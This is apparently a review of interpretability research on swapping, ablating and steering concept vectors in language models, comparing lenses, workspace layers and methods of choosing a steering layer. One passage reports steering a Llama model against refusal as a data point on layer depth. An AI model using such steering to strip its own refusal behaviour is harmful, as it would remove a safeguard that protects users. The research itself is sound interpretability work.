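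Exchanging one concept's template vector for another's can change the model's answer to fit the new concept. One prompt described Tchaikovsky only through the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* and asked for his nationality, and the model answered "Russian". When Tchaikovsky's vector was exchanged for Beethoven's, it answered "German", and the reverse exchange worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Exchanging the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change. Across 112 pairs of concepts, the success of J-lens exchanges dropped sharply when the concept had more than one token, while the success of template exchanges did not.

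This partly answers the objection about single tokens, but the template lens still needs a list of words chosen in advance and a few hundred model runs for each one. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the intermediate step. It may therefore be less reliable for finding which concepts a model is using than for exchanging a concept the experimenter already has in mind.

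### Which part of a concept's vector does the work?

Averaging over texts gives different vectors than the J-lens does, as Gangloff showed with reading and writing vectors that were nearly perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split each average into the best approximation they could build from a few J-lens vectors and the remainder. They then used each part in an exchange.

The first experiment again used prompts like the one about Soccer, in which the model selects an item from a category and then names it. The vectors came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and the J-space part consisted of up to 16 J-lens vectors. A trial counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five predictions.

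The second experiment used 90 two-hop prompts. For each intermediate concept, such as China, the experimenters averaged the hidden states over prompts that hint at the concept in different ways and ask different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space part of the resulting vector consisted of 25 J-lens vectors and typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance. In this experiment, the new answer had to rank first.

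| Vectors exchanged | Naming an item | Two-hop prompts |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the tokens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the average | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the average | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the experimenters clamped the relevant J-lens amounts so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space. The clamping removed all of the remainder's effect on naming and most of its effect on two-hop prompts.

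The figures for naming are less striking than they look. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The experimenters scaled all changes to the same size before comparing them, which enlarged the J-space part about four times as much as the remainder. The 59 and 5 percent therefore show the effects of the two directions at equal length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. Directions chosen for their effect on the model's words are also, unsurprisingly, good at changing the word it outputs.

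The two-hop results are stronger evidence because the intermediate concept never appears in the model's output. The J-space part worked as well as the tokens' own J-lens vectors, although the average it came from was computed without the J-lens. The remainder's 28 percent is substantial, but it falls to 6 percent when the J-space is kept from changing. So most of the information about a concept in an average over texts has little direct influence on the answer. This fits Gangloff's finding that reading vectors have to be very long to make a model name a concept.

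### What an exchange leaves unchanged

A model that reads a Spanish text uses the fact that it is Spanish in several ways, including to write the next sentence and to answer the question "What language is this?". Gurnee and colleagues tested whether both of these uses depend on the J-lens vector for "Spanish". They gave the model passages that never named their language, followed by different tasks, and exchanged the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one across the tokens of the question.

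| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages partway? | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the experimenters inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, and the model still noticed it after the exchange. Over eight passages, the exchange changed the answers to the first four kinds of question in essentially every trial and had almost no effect on the last two. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the concept was present even where the exchange had little effect.

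A second experiment used line lengths. When a model continues a text with fixed line widths, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, which requires a running count of characters. The experimenters exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token. Before the exchange, the model answered "46" when asked for the length of a line and "F" when asked for the first letter of that number. Afterward, it answered "65" and "S". But when it continued the text, it still broke the line at the same place. The pattern was the same in eleven passages.

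Each experiment has a weakness that the other avoids. The first exchanged concepts in the question but not in the passage, so the model could still pick up Spanish from the passage when continuing it. The second exchanged concepts at every token, but number words were absent from the J-lens while the model continued the text, and an exchange has no effect when neither concept is present. Together, the experiments make a reasonable case that models have a separate route for routine uses of a fact. Exchanging a concept at every token where it is clearly present would be a more decisive test.

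Gurnee and colleagues also removed concepts without replacing them. At each token and over a band of layers, they ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words that the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-hop prompts fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text was almost unaffected, but translation, summaries and sonnets became much worse. Performance on mathematical word problems declined much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could store the intermediate results in the written text.

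They call the tasks that survive "automatic", but admit that they cannot predict which tasks will survive. They even suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true of any model and could not be tested. The measurements are more informative than the label; for example, it was not obvious beforehand that translation would depend on these vectors while continuing a Spanish passage would not.

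### Tests on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so independent tests have to use other models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models on its *jacobian lens* page. The largest of these models is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a lens for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

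*JLence*, the reproduction on small open models, repeated the exchange of France for China on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. The exchange changed all three models' answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In the Gemma model, "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 before the exchange, and "Beijing" had a probability of 0.42 after it. The probability of "Asia" rose to between 0.70 and 0.96 across the three models. The basic result therefore does not depend on anything specific to Claude.

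*JLence* also applied the France-to-China exchange to a question about Germany's capital, where it should have no effect. The 7-billion-parameter model passed this test, with a probability of only about 0.005 for "Beijing". In the smallest model, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In the 9-billion-parameter model, "Beijing" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.72.

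Exchanging France for China can also alter a state that represents Germany, because the vectors for France and Germany may overlap. Suppose that France is (1, 0, 0), China is (0, 1, 0) and Germany is (0.7, 0, 0.71), so that the two European countries have a cosine of 0.7. A state with three units of Germany is then about (2.1, 0, 2.1). The swap moves the first entry, which represents France, to the second, which represents China, and gives (0, 2.1, 2.1). The dot product with China is now 2.1, and the dot product with Germany has fallen from 3 to 1.5. The exchange has replaced something like "European country" with "China". A successful answer about France therefore does not show that the vector is specific to France. Showing that requires a control, such as applying the same swap to a question about Germany.

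*JLence* did not reproduce the contrast between reporting and continuing. When it exchanged Spanish for French in models of all three sizes, the answer to the question about the language changed as expected, but the models also continued the Spanish passage in fluent French. Ablation was no more selective than the exchange. In the Gemma model, removing 40 J-space directions reduced the score on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, and removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8 percent. On routine tasks, removing the random directions reduced the score by 42.9 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the J-space directions.

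*JLence* attributes this failure to the size of the models. That is plausible, but the strength of the intervention may also have contributed. According to Neuronpedia, it is easy to overdo a swap in smaller models, and getting the desired result requires swapping at fewer layers. *JLence* exchanged the languages at 16 of the Gemma model's 42 layers. Its ablation also used the same set of directions for all texts in that model, whereas Gurnee and colleagues selected the active vectors at each token. The separation between reporting and continuing has so far been found only in Claude. Testing whether it holds more widely would require repeating the experiment on a large open model, with weaker swaps as well.

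The J-lens itself performed badly on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. An independent test compared it with the logit lens on versions with 124 and 355 million parameters, scoring each lens by how highly it ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens scored worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers in the larger one. At the remaining layer it was barely better, with a rank of 220 against 221. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not help.

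The J-lens's poor next-token predictions in the GPT-2 test are no surprise, since Gurnee and colleagues report that it is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. They count this in its favour, because a lens that jumps to the final answer hides the intermediate steps. In their comparison, ablating J-lens vectors for intermediate steps changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' vectors. But in the GPT-2 test the J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because its definition includes effects on later tokens.

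The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which may account for some of the difference. Model size may also matter. In *JLence*, the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but worse in those of the 7-billion-parameter model. At layer 19 of the larger model, the J-lens's top token matched the model's own prediction 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. But the J-lens did no better on the larger GPT-2 model than on the smaller one. The GPT-2 test gives good reason not to rely on the J-lens in very small models. It provides little evidence about the exchanges, because it compared the two lenses' predictions without exchanging any concepts.

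## In which layers does the arithmetic work?

Every operation described so far changes the hidden state at a chosen layer, and the same vector can work at one layer and have no effect at another. Function vectors work about a third of the way through a model and lose nearly all their effect in late layers, while the "capital of" vector that Merullo and colleagues found acts only near the end. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give a layer's relative depth as a percentage, with the first layer at 0 and the last at 100. In a 32-layer model with layers numbered from 0 to 31, layer 13 is at 13/31, or 42 percent.

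### The workspace layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how the J-lens vectors behave at 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found three regions, with boundaries at about 38 and 92 percent of the depth, and named the middle one the workspace.

One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares layers by the pattern of similarities among their J-lens vectors. Comparing the vectors directly would reveal little, because the vector for "cat" can point in a different direction at every layer. Two layers score high on CKA if the tokens whose vectors are close together at one layer also have vectors close together at the other. The scores grouped the layers into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end.

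Four other measures describe each layer separately:

- Peakedness is the excess kurtosis of the scores that the J-lens gives to all tokens. To calculate it, one subtracts the mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation, averages the fourth powers and subtracts 3. A bell curve gives 0. If one token in a hundred scores 1 and the rest score 0, the result is about 95, so a high value means that the lens singles out a few tokens.
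- Persistence is how often the top token at one position in the text is still the top token a few positions later, compared with the same text in shuffled order.
- Dimensionality is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. If they all lay close to one plane, two dimensions would be enough, and the lens could hardly tell most tokens apart.
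- Next-token accuracy is how often the lens's top tokens include the one that the model is about to write.

| Measure | Before 38% | 38–92% | After 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peakedness | About zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Low | High | Higher still |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |

The lens shows almost nothing in the early layers and mostly the next word in the last few. In between, it shows content that persists as the text continues. The exchange of China for France also covered a band of intermediate layers.

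All these measures depend on the J-lens, so the early layers might contain concepts that the lens cannot detect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked the lower boundary in a way that doesn't involve the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

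At each layer, they then measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In the early layers its position followed the mixture, so a 40 percent share of country A put the state roughly 40 percent of the way along. From about 38 percent of the depth, the state stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. Something in the model therefore does change at that depth, regardless of what the lens can detect. The two boundaries are still approximate, because sampling only 25 layers makes the changes look sharper than they are, and in some models the changes are more gradual.

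The workspace covers more than half of the model, and its layers are not interchangeable. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout at a depth of around 71 percent, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Presumably, 21 has to be exchanged for another number before the model uses it to calculate 42. Gurnee and colleagues also found a task in which the model needed the J-lens vectors from earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but those from later layers to name it.

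### Scanning every layer

Most steering experiments use averages over texts instead of J-lens vectors. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the best layers for such vectors in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion regardless of its merits). Each test question offered two answers, and the score B was the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

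Raj first added and subtracted each vector once at every layer and found the layer with the largest difference in the behaviour, B(+1) − B(−1). Raj then tried nine strengths between −2 and 2 at each of the nine layers around it, and chose the layer where the best increase and the best decrease in the behaviour had the largest sum.

The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, they were 17 to 19. The best layer thus depended more on the model than on the behaviour. In the three 32-layer models, layer 13 was best for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour. The gains at the selected layers also carried over to new questions. When Raj limited the strength to protect the models' other abilities, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to select the layers and 0.124 on the new ones.

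Layer 13, where these models are easiest to steer, may also be where steering one behaviour changes others the most. Raj steered each behaviour while measuring the other six, at seven depths between 25 and 75 percent, always adding a vector a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. On average, the other behaviours changed by 0.036 at a depth of 42 percent, and by only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

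Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found larger differences between tasks in three of the same models. They kept only the part of each vector along "flat" directions, in which a small change has little effect on the model's output, and counted how many inputs the vector moved the wrong way. For refusal, errors were fewest at layer 8 in Mistral, layer 10 in Llama 3.1 and layer 20 in Qwen2.5. For sentiment, they were fewest at layers 15, 16 and 21, respectively.

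However, Azizi and colleagues tried only three layers for each model and task. For sycophancy in Mistral these were layers 19, 20 and 21, so they did not test layer 13, which Raj chose. For refusal in Qwen2.5, the best of the three was layer 20, where the vector still moved 71 percent of the inputs the wrong way. Raj's scan is therefore better evidence of where steering works, although it used a different kind of vector and the two studies share only two behaviours.

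### Is the middle layer a good default?

Many researchers steer at the middle layer instead of scanning the layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) tested this rule by trying to change a model's answer from "London" to "Paris". The vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts whose answer is "Paris" and those for prompts whose answer is "London".

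In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, adding the vector at layer 13 did not change the model's text. Adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, adding the vector at layer 8 had no effect, while adding it at layer 13 made the model name Paris as the capital of England.

Billa found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with five larger sets of prompts, on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. Steering worked best at layers 22 to 24. At the middle layer, it changed the probability of the target word by at most 0.006.

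In a Llama model with 16 layers, steering against refusal worked from the middle layer (layer 8) onwards.

The following table combines these results with those of earlier experiments. Where a row lists several depths, they are in the same order as the concepts.

| Model | Concept | Operation | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Tasks such as giving the opposite | Adding a function vector | About 33% | Todd and colleagues |
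| GPT2-Medium | Capitals | Replacing MLP outputs | 78–100% | Merullo and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Concepts with J-lens vectors | Coordinate swap | 38–92% (workspace layers) | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Small Qwen and Gemma models | Countries, languages | Coordinate swap | About 33–67% | *JLence* |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Repetitive looping | Subtracting through the weights | 65% and 83% | Barry |
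| Llama 2 7B | Seven behaviours | Adding and subtracting | 35–42% | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seven behaviours | Adding and subtracting | 39–52% | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | Seven behaviours | Adding and subtracting | 42–48% | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Seven behaviours | Adding and subtracting | 63–70% | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal | Adding the flat part | 52%, 45%, 65%, 32% | Azizi and colleagues |
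| Mistral 7B | Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal | Adding the flat part | 48%, 61%, 68%, 26% | Azizi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal | Adding the flat part | 78%, 52%, 37%, 74% | Azizi and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | Paris for London | Adding | 88% (no effect at 52%) | Billa |
| OLMo-2-1B | Paris for London | Adding | 87% (no effect at 53%) | Billa |
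| Llama-3.2-1B | Refusal | Subtracting | 53–100% | Billa |

The middle layer is more useful as a starting point for a search than as a fixed choice, at least for broad behaviours. In Raj's 28 combinations of model and behaviour, the best layer was exactly in the middle only twice, but it was never more than about six layers away. Billa's results favour layers much closer to the end for making the model say one particular word.

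*JLence*, however, changed a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers about France by exchanging countries in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because the vectors differ. A J-lens vector accounts for what the remaining layers will do to it, whereas Billa's vector contains whatever distinguished the two sets of prompts at one layer. Billa reports the London experiment at only one strength, so its failure in the middle layer shows only that this vector didn't work there at that strength. Another vector or strength might.

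### Detecting a concept and changing it

The layer where a probe detects a concept best can be a poor place to steer. Billa's probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including the first, but steering at early layers had no effect. With the sequence prompts, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

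The 93 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target word, "November", as their answer. If the probe had to separate these 10 from the rest, always answering no would have been right 98 percent of the time.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) make a more convincing comparison in *TOPOSTEER*. They steered five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the trait. Averaged over the models, this probability was 75.3 percent without steering, 76.6 percent with steering at a random layer, and 76.5 percent with steering at the layer where the two kinds of text were easiest to separate. Choosing the layer by separability therefore worked no better than choosing it at random. In the smallest Qwen model, steering at the most separable layer lowered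 the probability from 64.3 to 61.1 percent.

A probe can succeed by using information that the rest of the model doesn't use. For example, in the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the last word is enough to predict "Thursday". A probe can learn to make that prediction from the first layer, long before the model has computed the answer. Changing the state along the probe's direction at that layer won't necessarily make the model predict a different day.

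A concept may also remain detectable after the model has finished using it. Once the model has retrieved the capital of France, replacing France with China in the hidden state no longer changes the answer, though a probe may still find France there. Steering therefore requires a layer where the concept is already in a form that later layers can use, but before they have used it.

### Methods of choosing a layer

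The most direct method is a full scan. Trying nine strengths at each of 32 layers takes 288 runs through the test questions. Raj's two stages take at most 145 runs, with 64 at two strengths and 81 around the best layer. Scanning is practical when the model only has to choose between two answers, but it takes a lot of compute when the model has to write whole texts and another model has to judge them. The advantage of a scan is that it measures the effect the experimenter wants, while methods that need less compute only predict it.

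Billa's alternative uses the logit lens. The score of a layer is

A(ℓ) = (prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first at layer ℓ) / (all prompts)

If the lens ranks the right answer first for 30 of 50 prompts at layer 20, that layer scores 0.6. The experimenter steers at the highest-scoring layer, or abandons this kind of vector if no layer scores above about 0.05. One ordinary run of each prompt gives the scores for all layers, so in a 32-layer model the method needs about a thirtieth as much compute as a scan.

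To test whether the score predicts which concepts can be steered, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "ancient" and "modern". Steering could be tested on 23 or 24 of them, depending on the model. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a family's highest score and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the continents had a highest score of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. For "ancient" and "modern", both numbers were zero.

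Part of the correlation comes from such pairs of zeros. Among families whose highest score was above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. The score can also be misleading for a single concept. Odd and even numbers scored as high as 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, but steering had almost no effect because the vector did not point towards the word "odd".

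The score also predicted the best layer for a given concept, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. Depth alone explains some of this, because both the score and the steering effect tend to rise towards the end of a model. After Billa adjusted for depth in Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of 0.51 remained. For four of the five larger sets of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest score achieved at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect. For the fifth set, geography, the highest score was at the last layer, where steering hardly worked. When that layer, where the logit lens behaves oddly, was left out, the highest remaining score was at the best layer. The tuned lens detects answers earlier, but using it led to a worse choice of layer for the other four sets.

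The method is therefore a good low-compute choice for concepts that correspond to a single word. It is harder to apply to a tone or a habit, for which no single next word is correct.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead look for layers where the difference vectors from the example texts point in similar directions. They have a model answer 100 questions under each of five pairs of opposite instructions, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer, and average the cosines between all pairs of these vectors. Suppose a layer has only two difference vectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, and their average, (0.9, 0.3), resembles both. If another layer has (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.6, and the average, (0.2, 0.4), represents neither well.

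This agreement score narrows down a scan but doesn't replace it. Robertson and colleagues had a search program try combinations of layer and strength, first over all layers and then over only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. They tested 20 concepts on three models with up to 70 billion parameters. With the restriction, the search needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95 percent of the best result. The final result was almost the same on average, but it was noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in one case by 10.8 points out of 100. Most of these failures occurred when agreement at the end of the prompt followed a different pattern across the layers from agreement in the model's answers, which an experimenter can check before steering.

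Nguyen and colleagues' topological score also uses the difference vectors, but it favours layers where they are spread out. It treats each difference vector as a point and measures the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines connecting all the points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), the length is 1 + 2 = 3. Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change this length, so the score ignores the average difference, which is the steering vector. (The average does affect an earlier step, which rescales each entry of the hidden states to make layers comparable.) The calculation requires comparing about 700 examples with one another at each layer, but no steered runs.

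In the experiment on personality traits, this method achieved an average probability of 78.0 percent when choosing a single layer. A variant that first scales every difference vector to length 1 achieved 79.2 percent, and LayerNavigator, an older method that combines separability with agreement, achieved 77.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two and three layers at once, for a total of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. The variant won ten of them and lost four, while the original version won seven and lost seven. The variant's better results do not fit well with their argument that the lengths of the differences matter, since the variant ignores those lengths. Much of the variant's lead comes from the smallest Qwen model. In the two larger Qwen models, all the methods were within one percentage point of each other when choosing a single layer.

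The two scores can lead to opposite choices of layer. When all differences are scaled to length 1, a long network means that they point in many directions, which Robertson and colleagues try to avoid. The studies used different models, and one judged free text while the other used questions with two possible answers, so neither study refutes the other. Until someone compares the scores on the same tasks, there is more direct evidence for using agreement to shorten a scan, and the topological score is best treated as a promising alternative when no scan is possible.

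All these methods choose one layer, or one set of layers, for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found that the best layer differs from prompt to prompt. They studied 13 behaviours in a 32-layer Llama 2 model and a 40-layer Qwen model, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rose with the steering strength. Choosing the best layer for each prompt increased this slope by 55 percent in the Llama model and 86 percent in the Qwen model, compared with using the best fixed layer. On average, a prompt's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 in the Qwen model.

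These gains are upper limits, because finding each prompt's best layer required trying every layer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt's text. Creating its training examples requires the same full scan as choosing a fixed layer, but training takes less than a minute and each prediction less than a second. The predicted layers gave better results than fixed ones on both models. A single "best layer" for a behaviour, as in Raj's scan, may therefore be a compromise, with some prompts working better at an earlier layer and others at a later one.

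## Why do those layers support it and others not?

Researchers have proposed a different explanation for each part of the model. In the early layers, the tokens may not yet have a settled meaning for a vector to change. The middle layers contain components that amplify concept vectors and copy them to other tokens. By the last layers, the next token is mostly determined, and little computation remains to act on a change.

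The idea that layers work in stages is older than the J-lens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy at predicting the next token. They proposed four stages, in which the early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, the next ones build features of the things mentioned, the second half turns these into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. The three regions that Gurnee later found in Claude with the J-lens look like a coarser version of these four stages.

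### Early layers have not settled what a token means

In the first layer, a hidden state contains little beyond the identity of its token. The prompt about the animal that spins webs does not contain the word "spider", so attention and the MLPs have to build that concept before an experimenter can exchange it for "ant".

A country that the prompt names is a different case, since its embedding identifies it from the start. Even then the model takes a while to commit. In the blending test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mixed the embeddings of two countries, A and B, the hidden state began to snap to one of them only at about 38 percent of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. If h_A and h_B are the states for the unmixed countries at the same layer, the position of a state h between them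 is

p = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

For example, if h_B = (0, 0), h_A = (4, 0) and h = (1.6, 1), then p = 6.4/16 = 0.4. In an early layer, increasing the share of A from 0.4 to 0.6 raises p by about 0.2. After the snap, the same change can take p from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The share at which p jumps differs between sentences. Even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible, the states in the middle and late layers usually ended up near one country or the other, depending on the sentence. The part of the state along the two J-lens vectors settled near one country somewhat earlier than the state as a whole.

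This may explain why weak additions in early layers often have no effect. If an experimenter adds a small vector for China to a state for France, the later layers may push the state back to France, as they do with a blend that is mostly France. But the experiment varied only the embeddings, so nobody has shown directly that the layers erase a steering vector in this way.

According to *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the early to middle layers build up a state at the last token of a subject such as "France", and the later layers then use this state to look up the fact that the prompt asks for. Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. In a prompt like "The capital of Germany is", they replaced the single hidden state at "Germany" with the state the same model has at "France", and the answer changed to "Paris". Such swaps produced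 the intended answer in a median of 55 percent of cases, over 16 relations that included capitals and authors, which is a lot for one state at one layer. But they chose the layers that worked best for each pair of models, so the figure doesn't show how quickly the success rate falls at earlier or later layers.

A concept may also need to settle after it has become easy to detect. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, followed the directions of 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, through 26 models. A concept's direction turns from layer to layer while the model assembles it, then settles. In 304 of the 442 combinations of model and concept, ablating the concept just after it had settled did more damage than ablating it at the layer where texts with and without it were easiest to separate. For negation in GPT-2-XL, ablating at the most separable layer left 59 percent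 of the separation intact, while ablating at the settled layer left 31 percent. These percentages measure how distinct the hidden states remain, not whether the model's answer changes. In the Gemma models, ablating at the settled layer did more damage in only 44 percent of cases.

### Middle layers amplify concept vectors and copy them

A vector can affect an answer only if later components respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this for MLPs by feeding a vector of length 1 into the MLP of the next layer and recording the length of the output. They then divided by the median length for random vectors:

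gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(random vector)‖

If random vectors typically give an output of length 0.2 and the vector for "spider" gives one of length 2, the gain of "spider" is 10. The median gain of J-lens vectors was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again at the end. The median gain of the vectors that single neurons write stayed near 1 throughout. Among sparse-autoencoder features, those that most resembled J-lens vectors had the highest gain, and the half that resembled them least had barely more gain than random vectors.

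This measurement is partly circular, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction with a large average effect on the model's output, and one way to have that effect is to get a strong response from the next MLP. The sparse autoencoder's features come from a separate method, but Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to sort them. The measurement also gives the MLP each vector alone, whereas in real use the vector is mixed with everything else in the hidden state, and the response may differ because MLPs are not linear. A gain of 10 is therefore rough evidence that the middle layers are sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't show what those layers compute from them.

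The evidence on attention heads is stronger because it includes an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that relay J-lens vectors from one token to another. The OV matrix of such a head, which determines what the head copies, must lengthen J-lens vectors more than random ones. It must also keep them recognisable, so that the transformed "spider" vector still resembles the original more than any other J-lens vector. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both criteria, scored each head by its worse rank, and kept the top 1 percent. As a control, they rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors at random, which changes their directions but preserves the angles between them. No group of heads relayed the rotated vectors nearly as well.

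They then set the output of the relaying heads to zero at every token. In the layers where this had the most effect, about 17 of the top 25 words in the J-lens stayed in the top 25, compared with 21 or 22 when they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers. The next-token prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. But when the model had to report a concept that they had injected during the user's turn, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 percent to 9 percent. It rose slightly when they disabled random heads instead.

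In that experiment, the concept is added at one token and the model has to name it many tokens later, so the concept must be carried between tokens. The heads that relay it are mostly in the first half of the workspace, between roughly 38 and 65 percent of the depth. A vector added at 80 percent comes after most of those heads, so it can still influence the token where it was added but has few ways to reach other tokens.

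Measurements on six open models fit this, but the source is weak. *J-space, open models* states that an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously and that its author, Elie, is not an expert in the field. The experiments compared how much a small change at one token affected the output at that token and at the next. The effect at the next token was at most a quarter as large, and only 3 to 6 percent as large in the deepest layers. In every model it dropped sharply at 60 to 70 percent of the depth, about where Claude's relaying heads become less common. Changes in the early layers lasted longest, so a lack of influence on later text does not explain why early steering fails.

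The components that respond to a vector may also matter within a layer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner argued in Anthropic's May 2026 updates that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

### Late layers have little left to compute

In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the next token. Little of the concept "orange" is left in those layers to exchange for another fruit.

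Adding a vector in the last layers still changes the output, because the vector goes almost straight to the unembedding, where it raises the scores of the tokens whose rows it resembles. But it can't set off a further step of computation. Adding "ant" there might make the model say "ant", but the layers needed to get from ants to 6 legs have already run. This limit would also explain why function vectors have almost no effect in late layers, while Billa's vector for the answer "Paris" works there.

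Steering a whole behaviour gets harder there. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal, steering with each at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 to find the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. Some features did not reach this threshold at any strength.

| Model | Layer | Features that missed | Average strength needed by the rest |
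|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 of 26 (77%) | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 of 26 (85%) | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 (48%) | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 of 42 (86%) | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 of 32 (72%) | 0% | 6.71 |

They also tried steering at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, 92 percent of the way through its layers, but left it out of the main analysis because it produced so much broken text. This suggests that steering in late layers can damage the output, though they didn't measure by how much.

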